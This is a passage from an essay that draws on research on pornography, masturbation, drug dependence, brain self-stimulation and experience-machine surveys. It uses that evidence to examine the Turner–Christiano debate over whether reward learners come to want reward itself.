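The fourth Natsal, which ran from 2022 to 2024, was the first to measure pornography use. *Scientists have been studying Britons' sex lives for more than 30 years* (Willmoth, 2026) reports that half of young women and almost nine in ten young men had watched some in the past year. When the polling firm Ipsos asked Britons aged 18 to 75 whether they had ever watched pornography, only 60% of men and 20% of women said yes. Some of the difference is probably due to Ipsos including older people, and some to people's reluctance to admit watching pornography.

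Most pornography use seems to go with masturbation. In *Associations Between Online Pornography Consumption and Sexual Dysfunction in Young Men*, an international web survey, 99% of participants had used pornography while masturbating, typically more than eight times in ten, and 18% never masturbated without it. Nine in ten viewers skipped to the best parts of videos, so they were presumably watching more for arousal than for the story. The participants were young men who volunteered for a survey about pornography and sexual problems, so they are unlikely to be typical.

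### Whether solitary sex replaces sex with a partner

Researchers have two models of how masturbation relates to partnered sex. In the compensatory model, people masturbate because they have too little sex with a partner or find it unsatisfying. In the complementary model, people who do more of one also do more of the other. *Relationship between Solitary Masturbation and Sexual Satisfaction*, a systematic review, notes that earlier studies mostly found the compensatory pattern in men and the complementary one in women, although some found no difference between the sexes.

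The third Natsal's figures on how often people had intercourse fit that division. Women who had it more often were more likely to masturbate, while the men who had it most often were less likely to. But both sexes also showed signs of compensating. Petrova reports that men and women were more likely to masturbate if they wanted more intercourse than they were having, were dissatisfied with their sex lives, or had a different level of interest in sex from their partner's.

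A man who masturbates because his girlfriend is away is compensating for a lack of sex, which is different from preferring to be alone. In the web survey of young men, 78% of those who were sexually active masturbated at least several times a week, only a little lower than the 90% among those without recent partnered sex.

A survey during the pandemic shows how much the two overlap in the wider population. In *Longitudinal Assessment of Sexual Behavior and Relationship Quality*, 65.0% of British participants in the second round had had sex with a partner in the previous four months, 67.0% had masturbated, and 89.6% had done something sexual of a physical kind, alone or with someone else. The share who had done both must therefore be at least

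65.0 + 67.0 − 89.6 = 42.4%

which is about two-thirds of everyone who had had partnered sex. Masturbation had also risen by nine percentage points since the first round, while partnered sex had stayed about the same.

Masturbation doesn't seem to satisfy the wish for a partner either. Kaye Wellings and colleagues (2019) found from the third Natsal that about half of women and nearly two-thirds of men would have liked sex more often, even though most of those men could masturbate whenever they had some privacy.

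The missing thing may still have been pleasure. Stuart Brody and Tillmann Krüger (2006) measured prolactin, a hormone that rises after orgasm and may contribute to feeling satisfied, and found a rise several times larger after intercourse than after masturbation. Their samples were small and the hormone is only an indirect measure, but masturbation may deliver less reward than intercourse, as sucralose does compared with sugar. We also can't learn from surveys how often people turned down a willing partner to masturbate, the choice that would best match Turner's pizza test.

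### The decline in partnered sex

If pornography and masturbation were replacing partners, partnered sex should have fallen as pornography became easier to get, and it has. *Los jóvenes tienen menos relaciones sexuales* (Cazeneuve, 2026) reports that the median number of times Britons aged 16 to 44 had had sex in the past four weeks fell from four in 1990–91 to three in 2010–12 and two in 2022–24. These medians include people who have never had sex, a growing group. Between the last two survey waves, the share of 16- to 24-year-olds who had never had sex rose from 18% to 38% among women and from 18% to 28% among men, according to *Brits are having less sex, but watching a lot of porn* (CBS News, 2026).

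In France, the share of women who had had intercourse in the past year fell from 86% in 1992 to 78% in 2023, and the share of men fell from 92% to 82%. The share of each who had ever masturbated rose over the same period. The Institute for Family Studies, an American group that promotes marriage, cites a similar decline in the United States, where the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who had gone a year without sex rose from 12% in 2010 to 24% in 2024.

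Wendy Macdowall, a researcher on the British survey Natsal, lists other changes over the same years, including worse mental health, less drinking, more time online and more young adults living with their parents. Natsal had not measured pornography use before, so it can't show whether use rose as sex declined. Even if use did rise, that would not show which change caused the other, since people without a partner have more reason to watch pornography.

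Comparing the sexes doesn't settle whether pornography explains the decline in sex either. Young British women watch less pornography than young men, yet the rise in people who had never had sex was twice as large among women, which is hard to explain if pornography was the main cause. But in France, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who had had intercourse in the past year fell more among men, from about 85% for both sexes in 2006 to 74% for men and 80% for women in 2023.

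American teenagers provide better evidence against the idea that masturbation is simply replacing partnered sex. Debby Herbenick and colleagues compared the 2009 Indiana survey with one from 2018 and found that the share of 14- to 17-year-olds who reported no sexual activity, alone or with a partner, had risen from 29% to 44% of boys and from 50% to 74% of girls. If these teenagers had been replacing partnered sex with masturbation, the group doing neither should not have grown. They may have become more guarded in their answers, but so far the decline looks more like a general loss of sexual activity than a switch to an easier source of pleasure.

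### Masturbation in other primates

Other animals masturbate too, and biologists have asked whether it benefits them. *The evolution of masturbation is associated with postcopulatory selection and pathogen avoidance* (Brindle, Ferguson-Gow and colleagues, 2023) draws on nearly 400 publications, questionnaires and personal reports covering 105 primate species. Masturbation was reported in 73% of the studies of wild males and 35% of those of wild females, so boredom in zoos can't explain it. Using the primate family tree, the researchers estimated a probability above 90% that masturbation was present in the common ancestor of apes and Old World monkeys, which lived more than 25 million years ago.

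The researchers tested two possible benefits of masturbation. It might help a male fertilise a female, either by arousing him beforehand so that he ejaculates quickly, before a rival interrupts, or by clearing out old sperm so that the next ejaculate is better. It might also protect him from sexually transmitted infections by flushing the urethra after mating.

If masturbation helps fertilisation, it should be more common in species whose females mate with several males, because sperm compete in those species. If it prevents infection, it should be more common in species that carry sexually transmitted infections. Brindle and colleagues tested each idea by comparing models in which masturbation evolved together with the other trait against models in which the two evolved separately. For males, the evidence that masturbation evolved together with multi-male mating was modest (2.44), and the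 evidence that it evolved together with infections was very strong (11.25). On the scale they used, values above 2 conventionally count as positive evidence and values above 10 as very strong. Species with infections almost never lost masturbation once they had it, while species without them often did.

Males of species with large testes, another sign of sperm competition, were no more likely to masturbate. Rainfall and living in the tropics, both rough guides to the risk of disease, made no difference either. The researchers found no support for either benefit in females, but they had much less data on them. The link with infections could also exist partly because closely studied species are more likely to have records of both masturbation and infections.

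Waterman (2010), in *The Adaptive Function of Masturbation in a Promiscuous African Ground Squirrel*, found that male Cape ground squirrels mostly masturbate after mating, and that dominant males, who mate more, do it more than subordinates. The hypothesis that masturbation protects against infection explains this much better than the idea that it is an outlet for males without mates. But *The Evolution of Masturbation in Birds* points out that the infection hypothesis only explains masturbation after mating. At other times, masturbation might have a different function, such as practice for young animals.

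Masturbation still serves fitness where it improves fertility or prevents disease, so in those cases it isn't a loophole. These benefits could explain why masturbation persisted in male primates, but they apply to little of what people do, and most human masturbation is probably still a loophole. For example, a teenage boy who has never had a partner has no sexually transmitted infection to flush out, and a woman of 60 can't improve her chances of conceiving.

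### Why selection left the habit alone

Turner discussed masturbation in an exchange of online comments with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Turner had argued that people learn from reward yet care about many other things, so other learners probably will too. Christiano thought this was very weak evidence. He argued that evolution could have selected for a particular kind of reinforcement learning and added other mechanisms, so people might care about the real world because selection had favoured those who did.

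In reply, Turner imagined an ancestor who cared only about rewarding feelings, such as those of eating bread, having sex or watching a son's birth. Doing these things was often the best way to get the feelings, so such a person might have left as many children as anyone else. Turner then raised the objection that someone who wanted only the feeling could masturbate and never mate, and selection would have had to prevent that. But Turner added that many people enjoy masturbating, even though it seems an obvious thing for selection to remove.

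Masturbation may have survived because selection could not remove it. Sex is pleasant because the genitals are sensitive to touch, and hands can reach them, so a mutation that made masturbation unrewarding might well have made sex less pleasant too. In that case, selection may never have stopped people from wanting reward directly, and their attachments to other things would be what reward learning ordinarily produces, as Turner supposed. Alternatively, there may have been little selection against masturbation, because people who masturbated still mated.

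The evidence supports the second explanation fairly strongly. Most people who have partners also masturbate, and most men who masturbate would like more sex with a partner. Masturbation must also have prevented few births. Men keep producing sperm, and if foragers had sex about 200 times for each birth, missing a few occasions would hardly have delayed the next baby. Masturbation may also have been rarer among our ancestors than it is now. Barry and Bonnie Hewlett (2010) found that Aka foragers and Ngandu farmers in central Africa had no word for masturbation and said it was rare or unknown, while married couples reported having sex several times a night. But nobody has measured whether people in such societies who masturbated more had fewer children.

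That still doesn't explain why masturbation never displaced mating. Christiano could answer that selection had already removed people who were content without a partner, leaving only those for whom masturbation was harmless. Alternatively, partnered sex may be more rewarding. A man who enjoys it more than masturbation will look for a partner whether he wants her company or only the pleasure.

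## Recreational drugs and direct stimulation of the brain

Drugs and brain electrodes can deliver a large reward without food, company or any achievement, so they are a better test than masturbation of whether people want reward itself.

Normally, the reward mechanism responds to the senses. When a hungry person bites into warm bread, signals from the mouth and gut reach cells in the midbrain, which release dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and nearby regions. Transporter proteins then clear the dopamine. Cocaine blocks these transporters, so dopamine builds up without any food. Nicotine excites the dopamine cells. Heroin suppresses the neurons that normally inhibit those cells, and it also acts on the opioid receptors involved in liking. An electrode makes nerve fibres in the same circuits fire. In the Q-learning formula, the drugs and the electrode all raise r, the reward just received,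 without changing the rest of the person's situation.

Someone who wanted reward above everything else should find this very attractive, unless the drawbacks would cost them more reward later.

### How many people use drugs, alcohol and nicotine

According to UNODC's *Global extent of drug use*, part of the UN's World Drug Report for 2026, 331 million people used a drug other than alcohol or tobacco in 2024. Most of them, 256 million, used cannabis, and 63 million people used opioids non-medically, according to UNODC's *List of findings*. The latest worldwide figures for drinking, in WHO's *Global status report on alcohol and health* (2024), are for 2019. SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026) has the results of a government survey of people aged 12 and over in the United States.

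| People | Any use | Heavy use | Disorder | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, aged 15–64, drugs, 2024 | About 6% in the past year | Not reported | 1.2% | UNODC |
| World, aged 15 and over, alcohol, 2019 | 44% | 17% binged in the past month | 7% | WHO |
| United States, drugs, 2025 | 24.0% in the past year | Not reported | 8.9% | SAMHSA |
| United States, alcohol, 2025 | 44.4% in the past month | 5.0% binged on five or more days in the past month | 8.9% | SAMHSA |

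People have a drug or alcohol disorder if their use repeatedly causes problems, such as illness or neglect of work and family. Worldwide, about one drug user in five and one drinker in six has a disorder. In the United States, the number of people with a drug disorder is 37% of the number who used drugs. This figure is higher than the worldwide one partly because the American definition includes mild cases. Addiction Policy Forum reports that 54.1% of Americans with a drug or alcohol disorder in 2025 had a mild one and 22.5% had a severe one, so about 3.4% of the population had a severe disorder. The 37% may also be too high because SAMHSA's count of people with disorders includes those whose disorder involves a prescription drug they took as directed, but its count of drug users excludes such use.

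Tobacco has more users than all illegal drugs together. WHO (2025) estimates that 1.2 billion people used it in 2024, or one adult in five, down from 1.38 billion in 2000. The estimate counts all users, whether or not they are addicted, although the headline of WHO's announcement describes them all as addicted. Cougle, Hakes and colleagues (2016), in *Probability and Correlates of Dependence Among Regular Users*, found that 46% of Americans who had used nicotine in the past year were dependent on it. Americans seem to be changing how they take nicotine. Cigarette smoking fell from 16.0% in 2021 to 12.4% in 2025, while vaping rose from 8.3% in 2022 to 10.1%.

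### How many users become dependent

The share of a population that becomes dependent on a drug reflects both how many people try it and how likely those people are to become dependent. Anthony, Warner and Kessler (1994), in *Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants*, found that 14.1% of Americans aged 15 to 54 had at some time been dependent on alcohol and only 0.4% on heroin. But 91.5% had drunk alcohol and only 1.5% had tried heroin, so people who had tried heroin were more likely to have become dependent on it than drinkers were on alcohol.

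Anthony and colleagues diagnosed dependence when a person had at least three of nine symptoms, including withdrawal, failed attempts to cut down and continued use despite known harm. Two later studies used a larger American survey, which interviewed 43,093 adults in 2001–02 and most of them again three years later. Cougle and colleagues studied frequent users, and Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated the chance of becoming dependent over a lifetime in *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (2011).

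| Substance | Ever dependent, among people who had tried it | Lifetime chance of dependence, among users | Dependent in the past year, among weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 31.9% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Heroin | 23.1% | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Cocaine | 16.7% | 20.9% | 49.9% |
| Alcohol | 15.4% | 22.7% | 11.0% |
| Cannabis | 9.1% | 8.9% | 17.0% |
| Source | Anthony and colleagues | Lopez-Quintero and colleagues | Cougle and colleagues |

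The two lifetime figures for nicotine differ so much partly because dependence on it can take decades to appear. In Lopez-Quintero and colleagues' study, half of the cases of nicotine dependence had appeared within about 27 years of first use, compared with about four years for cocaine. In a passage quoted by Drug Policy Facts, they put the chance of dependence within ten years at 15.6% for nicotine and 14.8% for cocaine. They also probably left out many people who had tried a cigarette and disliked it, because they counted fewer than half of their participants as nicotine users, whereas 76% of Americans in Anthony and colleagues' paper had smoked at least once.

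These rates are better evidence about motives than the population rates, because they describe people who have had the reward. About five in six people who had tried cocaine had not become dependent, whereas most would have if one experience of a powerful reward were enough to make people pursue it above all else. This is more striking because people who choose to try cocaine are probably more inclined than average to like it, although a household survey misses users who have died or are in prison.

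One or two doses may not be enough for someone to learn to want a drug, so it helps to look at weekly users. About half of the weekly cocaine users studied by Cougle and colleagues were dependent on the drug. But the study included only 58 such users, and some people use a drug weekly because they are already dependent. It is therefore hard to know how likely a typical person would be to become dependent if they took cocaine regularly.

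The table also shows that dependence doesn't closely follow pleasure. Few smokers would call a cigarette more enjoyable than cocaine, yet nicotine users are more likely than cocaine users to become dependent. Cigarettes are legal and convenient, and a smoker who takes ten puffs from each of 20 cigarettes gets 200 small doses a day.

### Heroin in Vietnam

American soldiers in Vietnam could buy heroin that was about 90% pure for around $6 a day. In 1971, two congressmen reported that 10–15% of servicemen were addicted. President Nixon's drug adviser then had the military test soldiers' urine before they went home, and commissioned the sociologist Lee Robins to find out what happened to them. Robins chose 450 enlisted men at random from those who returned that September, and another 450 who had tested positive for opiates. Her team interviewed 95% of them 8 to 12 months later and took urine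 samples from nearly as many.

Hall and Weier (2016) reviewed Robins' findings in *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans*. In the random sample, 34% had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20% had used opiates heavily enough to have at least two days of withdrawal symptoms. Of all the men, 10% used heroin in their first year home and just under 1% became addicted again, which is about one in twenty of those who had been addicted in Vietnam. Over three years, 5% of the veterans were addicted at some point.

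Doctors found this hard to believe, because more than 90% of the heroin addicts they treated in the United States relapsed within a year. But patients are not typical of everyone who becomes addicted. The few veterans who became addicted again and sought treatment relapsed about as often as other patients.

Most of the men said they could easily have found heroin at home. They said they avoided it because they feared addiction, illness and arrest, and because friends and family disapproved. American heroin was also less than 10% pure and cost $20 a bag, so injecting was the only economical way to take it, but most of the soldiers had previously smoked or sniffed it.

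The veterans went on using cannabis at much the same rate, and three years after their return more than a third had a serious drinking problem. In Vietnam, the army had allowed enlisted men only beer, and some heavy drinkers had apparently used heroin instead. A person who cared only about pleasure would switch drugs like this as prices and risks changed, but so would someone who wanted relief from boredom, homesickness or bad sleep, which the soldiers mentioned alongside getting high.

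Heroin use among soldiers in Vietnam shows that a low rate of drug use can understate how many people would use a drug if it were cheap and easy to take. The soldiers were more than 20 times as likely to have used heroin as the Americans whom Anthony and colleagues surveyed two decades later. The comparison is rough because the soldiers were young men at war, but cheap, pure heroin that they could smoke clearly attracted many who would never have injected it. Still, about two-thirds of the soldiers did not use heroin in Vietnam, and most who did used it less than daily.

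Even people with severe addictions often stop eventually. *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health* followed a group of Australians, nearly all dependent on heroin at the start. Among those who could still be interviewed after 18 to 20 years, 14.5% were dependent on heroin, though 83.0% had used some other substance in the past month.

### Rats that stimulated their own brains

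In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported an experiment in which they put electrodes into the brains of rats and placed each rat in a box with a lever. Each press delivered a weak current for up to half a second. Rats with an electrode in the septal area, near the front of the brain, spent at least three-quarters of their time pressing the lever, and stopped soon after the researchers turned off the current. Many people still cite the experiment as proof that animals will choose pure pleasure over everything else.

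Olds later found that some rats pressed about 2,000 times an hour for a full day, until they were exhausted. They would also cross an electrified floor to reach the lever, enduring stronger shocks than hungry rats would for food. Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy (1965) gave rats one hour a day in which they could press either for brain stimulation or for their only food. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept choosing the stimulation and starved.

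The one-hour limit matters because the rats had to choose between food and stimulation the whole time food was available. Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer (1964) instead let rats stimulate themselves at any hour for weeks. After a burst of heavy pressing, the rats settled into a routine that included eating and sleeping. The starving rats show that an animal can choose reward over survival, but not that it will always do so when given the chance.

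The rats may not have been enjoying themselves, although Olds called these parts of the brain "pleasure centers". In 1991 Valenstein and Kent Berridge stimulated the hypothalamus of rats at sites that made them eat eagerly. The rats did not lick their lips at sugar any more than usual, and if anything showed more signs of disgust. The current seems to have made them want food without making it taste better. Similarly, a current could keep a rat pressing by making it want to press again, without giving it pleasure.

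### Drugs against sweet water and company

Rats given unlimited cocaine can also take it until they die. Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise (1985) let rats inject themselves at any time of day, and within a month 90% of those on cocaine had died, compared with 36% of those on heroin. But these rats lived alone in bare cages, with food and water but little to do.

In a 2007 experiment, Magalie Lenoir, Serge Ahmed and colleagues in Bordeaux let rats choose between two levers. One delivered cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day the rats first tried each lever separately, then had eight trials, ten minutes apart, in which choosing one reward meant giving up the other. Almost all the rats (94%) came to prefer saccharin. Neither raising the dose of cocaine nor weeks of heavy cocaine use beforehand reversed the preference.

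The group later pooled results from 184 rats. Even among those that had taken the most cocaine, fewer than 15% preferred it to the sweet alternative. With heroin, by contrast, the share of rats that preferred the drug to saccharin rose from 11% among those with the least past use to 51% among those with the most. In Sweden, Eric Augier, Markus Heilig and colleagues (2018) found that about 15% of rats chose alcohol over saccharin.

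Saccharin contains no energy, so the rats that turned down cocaine were choosing one reward with no biological benefit over another. They may have preferred saccharin because it was more rewarding or because its reward came sooner. Rats taste saccharin at once, while cocaine takes several seconds to affect the brain. Ahmed's own group tested the role of timing in 2021 by making rats wait longer for both rewards, so that the difference in timing mattered less. The rats' preference shifted toward cocaine. Their original choice therefore doesn't show that rats care about something besides reward.

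Other studies have found stronger preferences for drugs. Kerri Kerstetter, Tod Kippin and colleagues (2012) found that female rats chose cocaine over food more often than males did. Thomas Aigner and Robert Balster (1978) offered rhesus monkeys cocaine or food every 15 minutes for eight days, and the monkeys chose cocaine almost every time and lost weight. In later experiments, monkeys chose cocaine less often when the dose was smaller or the food portion was larger. These results suggest that cocaine competes with other rewards rather than overriding them all.

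Marco Venniro, Yavin Shaham and colleagues (2018) gave rats that had learned to inject themselves with heroin or methamphetamine a choice between two levers. One delivered the drug, and the other opened a door that let them interact with another rat for a minute. The rats almost always chose the other rat, even those that had met the researchers' criteria for addiction. When the researchers delayed the meeting or paired it with a shock, many of the rats returned to the drug.

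The rats lived alone between sessions, which probably made company more valuable to them. The result also doesn't hold for every drug. Nathan Marchant and colleagues (2023) used a similar procedure with alcohol and found that rats preferred the alcohol to company.

People with addictions respond to alternatives too. Stephen Higgins and colleagues (1994) gave cocaine-dependent patients counselling, and half of them could also earn vouchers for goods whenever their urine was free of cocaine. The patients who could earn vouchers stayed off cocaine for an average of 11.7 weeks in a row, compared with 6.0 weeks for the others. Since such modest rewards made a difference, cocaine was probably not the only thing these patients wanted.

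### People with electrodes

A few people have been able to stimulate their own brains. In the early 1960s Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, gave two patients belts with buttons connected to electrodes in different parts of their brains. One, who had narcolepsy, preferred the button for the septal area. He said it felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach one no matter how often he pressed the button. He also used the button to stay awake at work.

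The other patient, who had epilepsy, most often pressed a button that did not feel good. It made him feel that he was about to recall a memory, and he kept pressing to try to recall it, which left him frustrated and irritable. How often he pressed a button was therefore a poor measure of how much pleasure it gave him.

Heath's most famous patient, known as B-19, pressed a button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session in about 1970 and protested when the researchers took it away. The experiment is now notorious because Heath was trying to change the man's sexual orientation. Berridge has pointed out that there is no record of B-19 describing intense pleasure. He reported sexual arousal and a desire to continue, so what he felt may have been closer to wanting than liking.

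Russell Portenoy and colleagues (1986) described a woman who had an electrode implanted in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations, and she began to use it all day. She stopped washing, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she asked relatives to keep the device from her, but then demanded it back. This is the closest human case to the starving rats, but her efforts to limit her access suggest that she did not simply want as much stimulation as possible.

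Matthis Synofzik and colleagues (2012) described a German patient who reacted differently. He had an electrode in the nucleus accumbens to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. As his doctors raised the voltage, he became happier, until the happiness was so strong that it frightened him and he preferred a lower setting. The next day he asked whether he could go home feeling a little happier. The doctors refused, and he accepted their decision.

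These patients were ill, and researchers are more likely to publish unusual cases, so we can't use these cases to estimate how many healthy people would become attached to such a device. They do show that a person can come to use a brain electrode compulsively, even when it gives little pleasure.

### Why people don't buy pleasure implants

No company seems to sell a brain implant for pleasure, although the basic technique is more than 70 years old. This might be surprising if most people wanted reward for its own sake.

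The risk of surgery explains much of why people rarely seek brain stimulation for pleasure, and it could deter even someone who cared only about pleasure. Surgeons have implanted stimulators in well over 100,000 people, mainly to treat Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders. About one or two in a hundred suffer bleeding in the brain, and others develop infections. The operation also costs tens of thousands of dollars.

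The law also limits the use of brain implants for pleasure. Regulators approve implants to treat illness, and a surgeon who gave one to a healthy person for pleasure might lose the right to practise. Millions of people take illegal drugs, but implants would be harder to supply illegally than heroin, which dealers can sell on a street corner, because brain surgery needs an operating theatre and a skilled team. The absence of an illegal trade in implants is therefore much weaker evidence about demand than an absence of illegal heroin would be.

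Most people also don't know that such stimulation is possible, and those who do have little reason to expect it to be wonderful. Heath's patient couldn't reach the climax he was seeking, and Portenoy's was miserable. An electrode that reliably gives great pleasure without compulsion or distress may not exist yet, so we can't say that people have rejected one. Some people would no doubt refuse even a perfect device for fear that it would change what they cared about, but we can't tell how many from sales figures.

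### Wanting a drug more while enjoying it less

Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use makes the brain's wanting system more sensitive to the drug and to reminders of it. This could lead addicts to keep taking a drug even if it doesn't feel especially good, though people often assume that pleasure is the reason. A smoker may crave a cigarette at the sight of a lighter and then barely notice smoking it.

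Nora Volkow and colleagues (1997) found signs of this separation in people. They gave a stimulant similar to cocaine to 20 people who had been addicted to cocaine but had stopped using it, and to 23 people who had never been addicted to it. The former users had a smaller dopamine response in the striatum, the region that includes the nucleus accumbens, and reported a weaker high, but the drug made them crave cocaine.

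However, enjoyment doesn't always disappear. *Dopamine D1 Receptor Gene Variation Modulates Opioid Dependence Risk* reports the memories of about 400 people addicted to opioids. Of these, 65% recalled an uncomfortable first dose, but after becoming dependent, 87% felt some pleasure from the drug and 53% often felt intense pleasure. First doses commonly cause nausea, while later doses relieve withdrawal, which may feel very good. The participants weren't asked to compare early and late stages of their addiction, so their pleasure may still have faded over the years.

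The neuroscientist David Redish (2004) used reinforcement learning to explain how wanting could keep growing without any growth in pleasure. The Q-learning formula is equivalent to

new Q = old Q + α × surprise

where surprise is the difference between the reward a learner gets, including what it can now expect later, and what it had predicted. Dopamine seems to carry a signal like this. When someone eats the same bread every day, their prediction becomes accurate, surprise falls to zero and the value they place on bread stops rising. But cocaine raises dopamine chemically, however well the person predicted its effects. If this extra dopamine is D, then surprise can never fall below D, and every dose raises the drug's value by at least α × D.

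Leigh Panlilio and colleagues (2007) tested a consequence of this theory. A rat that has learned that a tone predicts food will learn little about a light that later appears with the tone, because the food is no longer a surprise. If cocaine always produced surprise, rats given cocaine instead of food should still learn about the light. They learned little about it, so the brain seems able to adjust its predictions to cocaine. Redish's simple version is also hard to reconcile with Ahmed's rats, which mostly chose saccharin even after long cocaine use. It still shows that a learner can come to pursue something more and more strongly without enjoying it more.

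The psychiatrist George Ainslie makes a different distinction. Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, argues that the brain chooses drugs by the same process as anything else, and that addiction differs only in being a temporary preference. One cause is that people overvalue rewards that are very near. In a common model, the present value of a reward is

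value = size ÷ (1 + k × delay)

Suppose k is 1 per day and, before discounting, taking a drug one night is worth 50 and feeling well the next day is worth 90. A week before that night, the drug is worth 50 ÷ 8 = 6.25 and feeling well is worth 90 ÷ 9 = 10, so the person plans to abstain. On the night itself, the drug is worth 50 and feeling well is worth only 90 ÷ 2 = 45, so they take it. With the constant γ of Q-learning, this reversal would never happen, because each extra day of delay would shrink both values by the same proportion.

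In Ainslie's view, someone who considered the alternatives and calmly preferred heroin every day of the year would just have an unusual goal. But most people with addictions plan to stop, hide their supplies from themselves or enter treatment, which suggests that much of the time they want other things more than the drug.

The claim that drug users pursue pleasure is most plausible for people who take cocaine at a party or drink wine with friends, although the party and the friends matter too. It is less plausible for people with long addictions, even though their behaviour looks most like the constant pursuit of reward. A smoker who buys nicotine patches in the hope of never wanting another cigarette is still working for reward, but is also trying to stop wanting it.

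## Offers of pleasure alone, and drugs that reduce appetite

Real drugs and electrodes bring illness, expense and often disappointment, so it is hard to tell whether people avoid them because they want something other than pleasure. Philosophers can instead imagine a device with no such drawbacks. The best-known example is Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974), a passage in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. In it, imagined neuropsychologists can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick asks whether you should plug in for life.

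He expected most people to refuse. He argued that we want to do things, not just feel as if we are doing them, and that we want to be a certain kind of person, which someone floating in a tank is not. In a 1989 version quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines, everyone else can use one too, and you forget that you entered.

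Philosophers long expected people to refuse offers of pleasure alone, and treated this as a decisive objection to hedonism, the theory that only pleasure is good for a person in itself. They later tested the objection with surveys, whose answers are also evidence about what people want.

### Who would enter the machine

Dan Weijers asked first-year students in New Zealand about several versions of the experience machine for *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), and later asked American online workers for *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). Felipe De Brigard's 2010 experiment, described in The Chronicle of Higher Education, reversed the offer by telling American students that they were already in a machine. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Rowland made the machine no more enjoyable than real life. PhilPapers' *Survey Results*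 lists philosophers' answers from 2020.

| What people had to decide | People | Chose the machine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to enter Nozick's machine | 79 students | 16% | Weijers (2013) |
| Whether to enter the machine | 1,642 philosophers | 13% | PhilPapers |
| Whether to stay in, knowing nothing about life outside | 24 students | 46% | The Chronicle of Higher Education |
| Whether to stay in, with a prison cell outside | 24 students | 87% | The Chronicle of Higher Education |
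| Whether to stay in, with life as a millionaire outside | 24 students | 50% | The Chronicle of Higher Education |
| What is best for a stranger, if the machine is much more enjoyable | 77 students | 55% | Weijers (2013) |
| What is best for a stranger, if both lives are equally enjoyable | 81 online workers | 10% | Rowland |
| What is best for yourself, ignoring effects on others | 140 online workers | 42% | Weijers (2018) |
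| The same, if your family and friends enter machines of their own | 101 online workers | 68% | Weijers (2018) |

Among the philosophers, 77% would not enter and 10% gave some other answer. PhilPapers' *Editors' thoughts* raises the possibility that the survey should have asked whether entering was rational. Someone could think it rational to enter and still refuse.

Most people turn down Nozick's original machine, as he expected, but in several of the other versions that majority disappears.

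### Status quo, distrust and duty

In De Brigard's version, participants imagine learning that their whole life has been a computer program, and choose whether to leave. About half chose to stay when they were told nothing about their life outside, and most did when told it was in a maximum-security prison. If people cared about reality above all, nearly everyone would have left. De Brigard concluded that people prefer the life they already have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias.

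His groups were tiny, and the results for the unknown life and the millionaire's life differ by one student. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes only the prison result, which exaggerates the effect, since someone can value reality highly and still prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. Rowland also points out that reversing the offer doesn't remove the bias, because the machine is now the familiar option. People who leave also lose everyone they thought they knew. When Basil Smith (2011) stressed that leaving would mean starting life over, 71% of a more varied group chose to stay.

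Weijers tried to remove the distortions one at a time. Telling students to assume that the machine always worked, and to ignore the effects on their families, raised the share choosing it by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger named Boris added another 12. The last version supposed that Boris had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, so that neither choice was the familiar one, and this added 12 more. In that version, 42 of 77 students favoured the machine, as did 75 of 124 in an earlier run of a very similar question.

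Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2018) mentions people who refuse the experience machine but would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Some researchers treat this as a sign of bias. But advising someone to enter means judging what would be good for them, which isn't the same as wanting it for oneself. It could equally be that people want things they don't think of as part of their own well-being, such as finishing a piece of work or looking after a particular child.

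Many refusals come from people who don't accept the terms of the offer. Of the students who turned down Nozick's machine, 34% gave reasons that contradicted his description, such as a fear that it would break down. Another 10% called the machine scary or unnatural, or otherwise reacted to things Weijers thought they had imagined. Without these students, about 37 refused and 13 accepted, so roughly three-quarters still refused. The philosopher Ben Bramble worries that wiping enough of someone's memory to make the machine convincing might amount to killing them. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion to status quo bias as an explanation, and a lifelong choice is risky.

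In Löhr's survey, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality did not follow the instructions, either misreading the scenario or adding to it, compared with 39% of other people.

Some philosophers refused to plug in because of their families. Nozick had told readers to set such duties aside, since everyone else can plug in too, but one philosopher still answered, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." This answer breaks the rules of the thought experiment, so a philosopher studying well-being has reason to discard it. But it is fairly good evidence about motives, because someone who can't set their family aside even in imagination probably doesn't value them only for the pleasure they bring.

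### How much pleasure people would give up

When Rowland told people that Boris would be equally happy either way, 73 of 81 chose real life for him over the experience machine. Seven of the eight who chose the machine had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The survey had no box for "it makes no difference", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a serious flaw, but only one of the 73 wrote that they would have ticked it. A bigger problem is that Boris gives up no happiness by living in reality, so anyone who suspects that reality matters even slightly has a reason to choose it for him. The result is therefore good evidence that people care about something besides how life feels, but not that they care about it a great deal.

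In Weijers's American surveys, the share of people who thought they should enter the machine rose from 42% to 68% when their family and friends were leaving for machines of their own. This suggests that people care more about their families than about reality in general, but real life without family or friends would also be much less happy, so someone who cared only about pleasure would change their answer too. People who had felt depressed more often in the past week were more willing to enter, though Weijers had not yet corrected for testing many traits.

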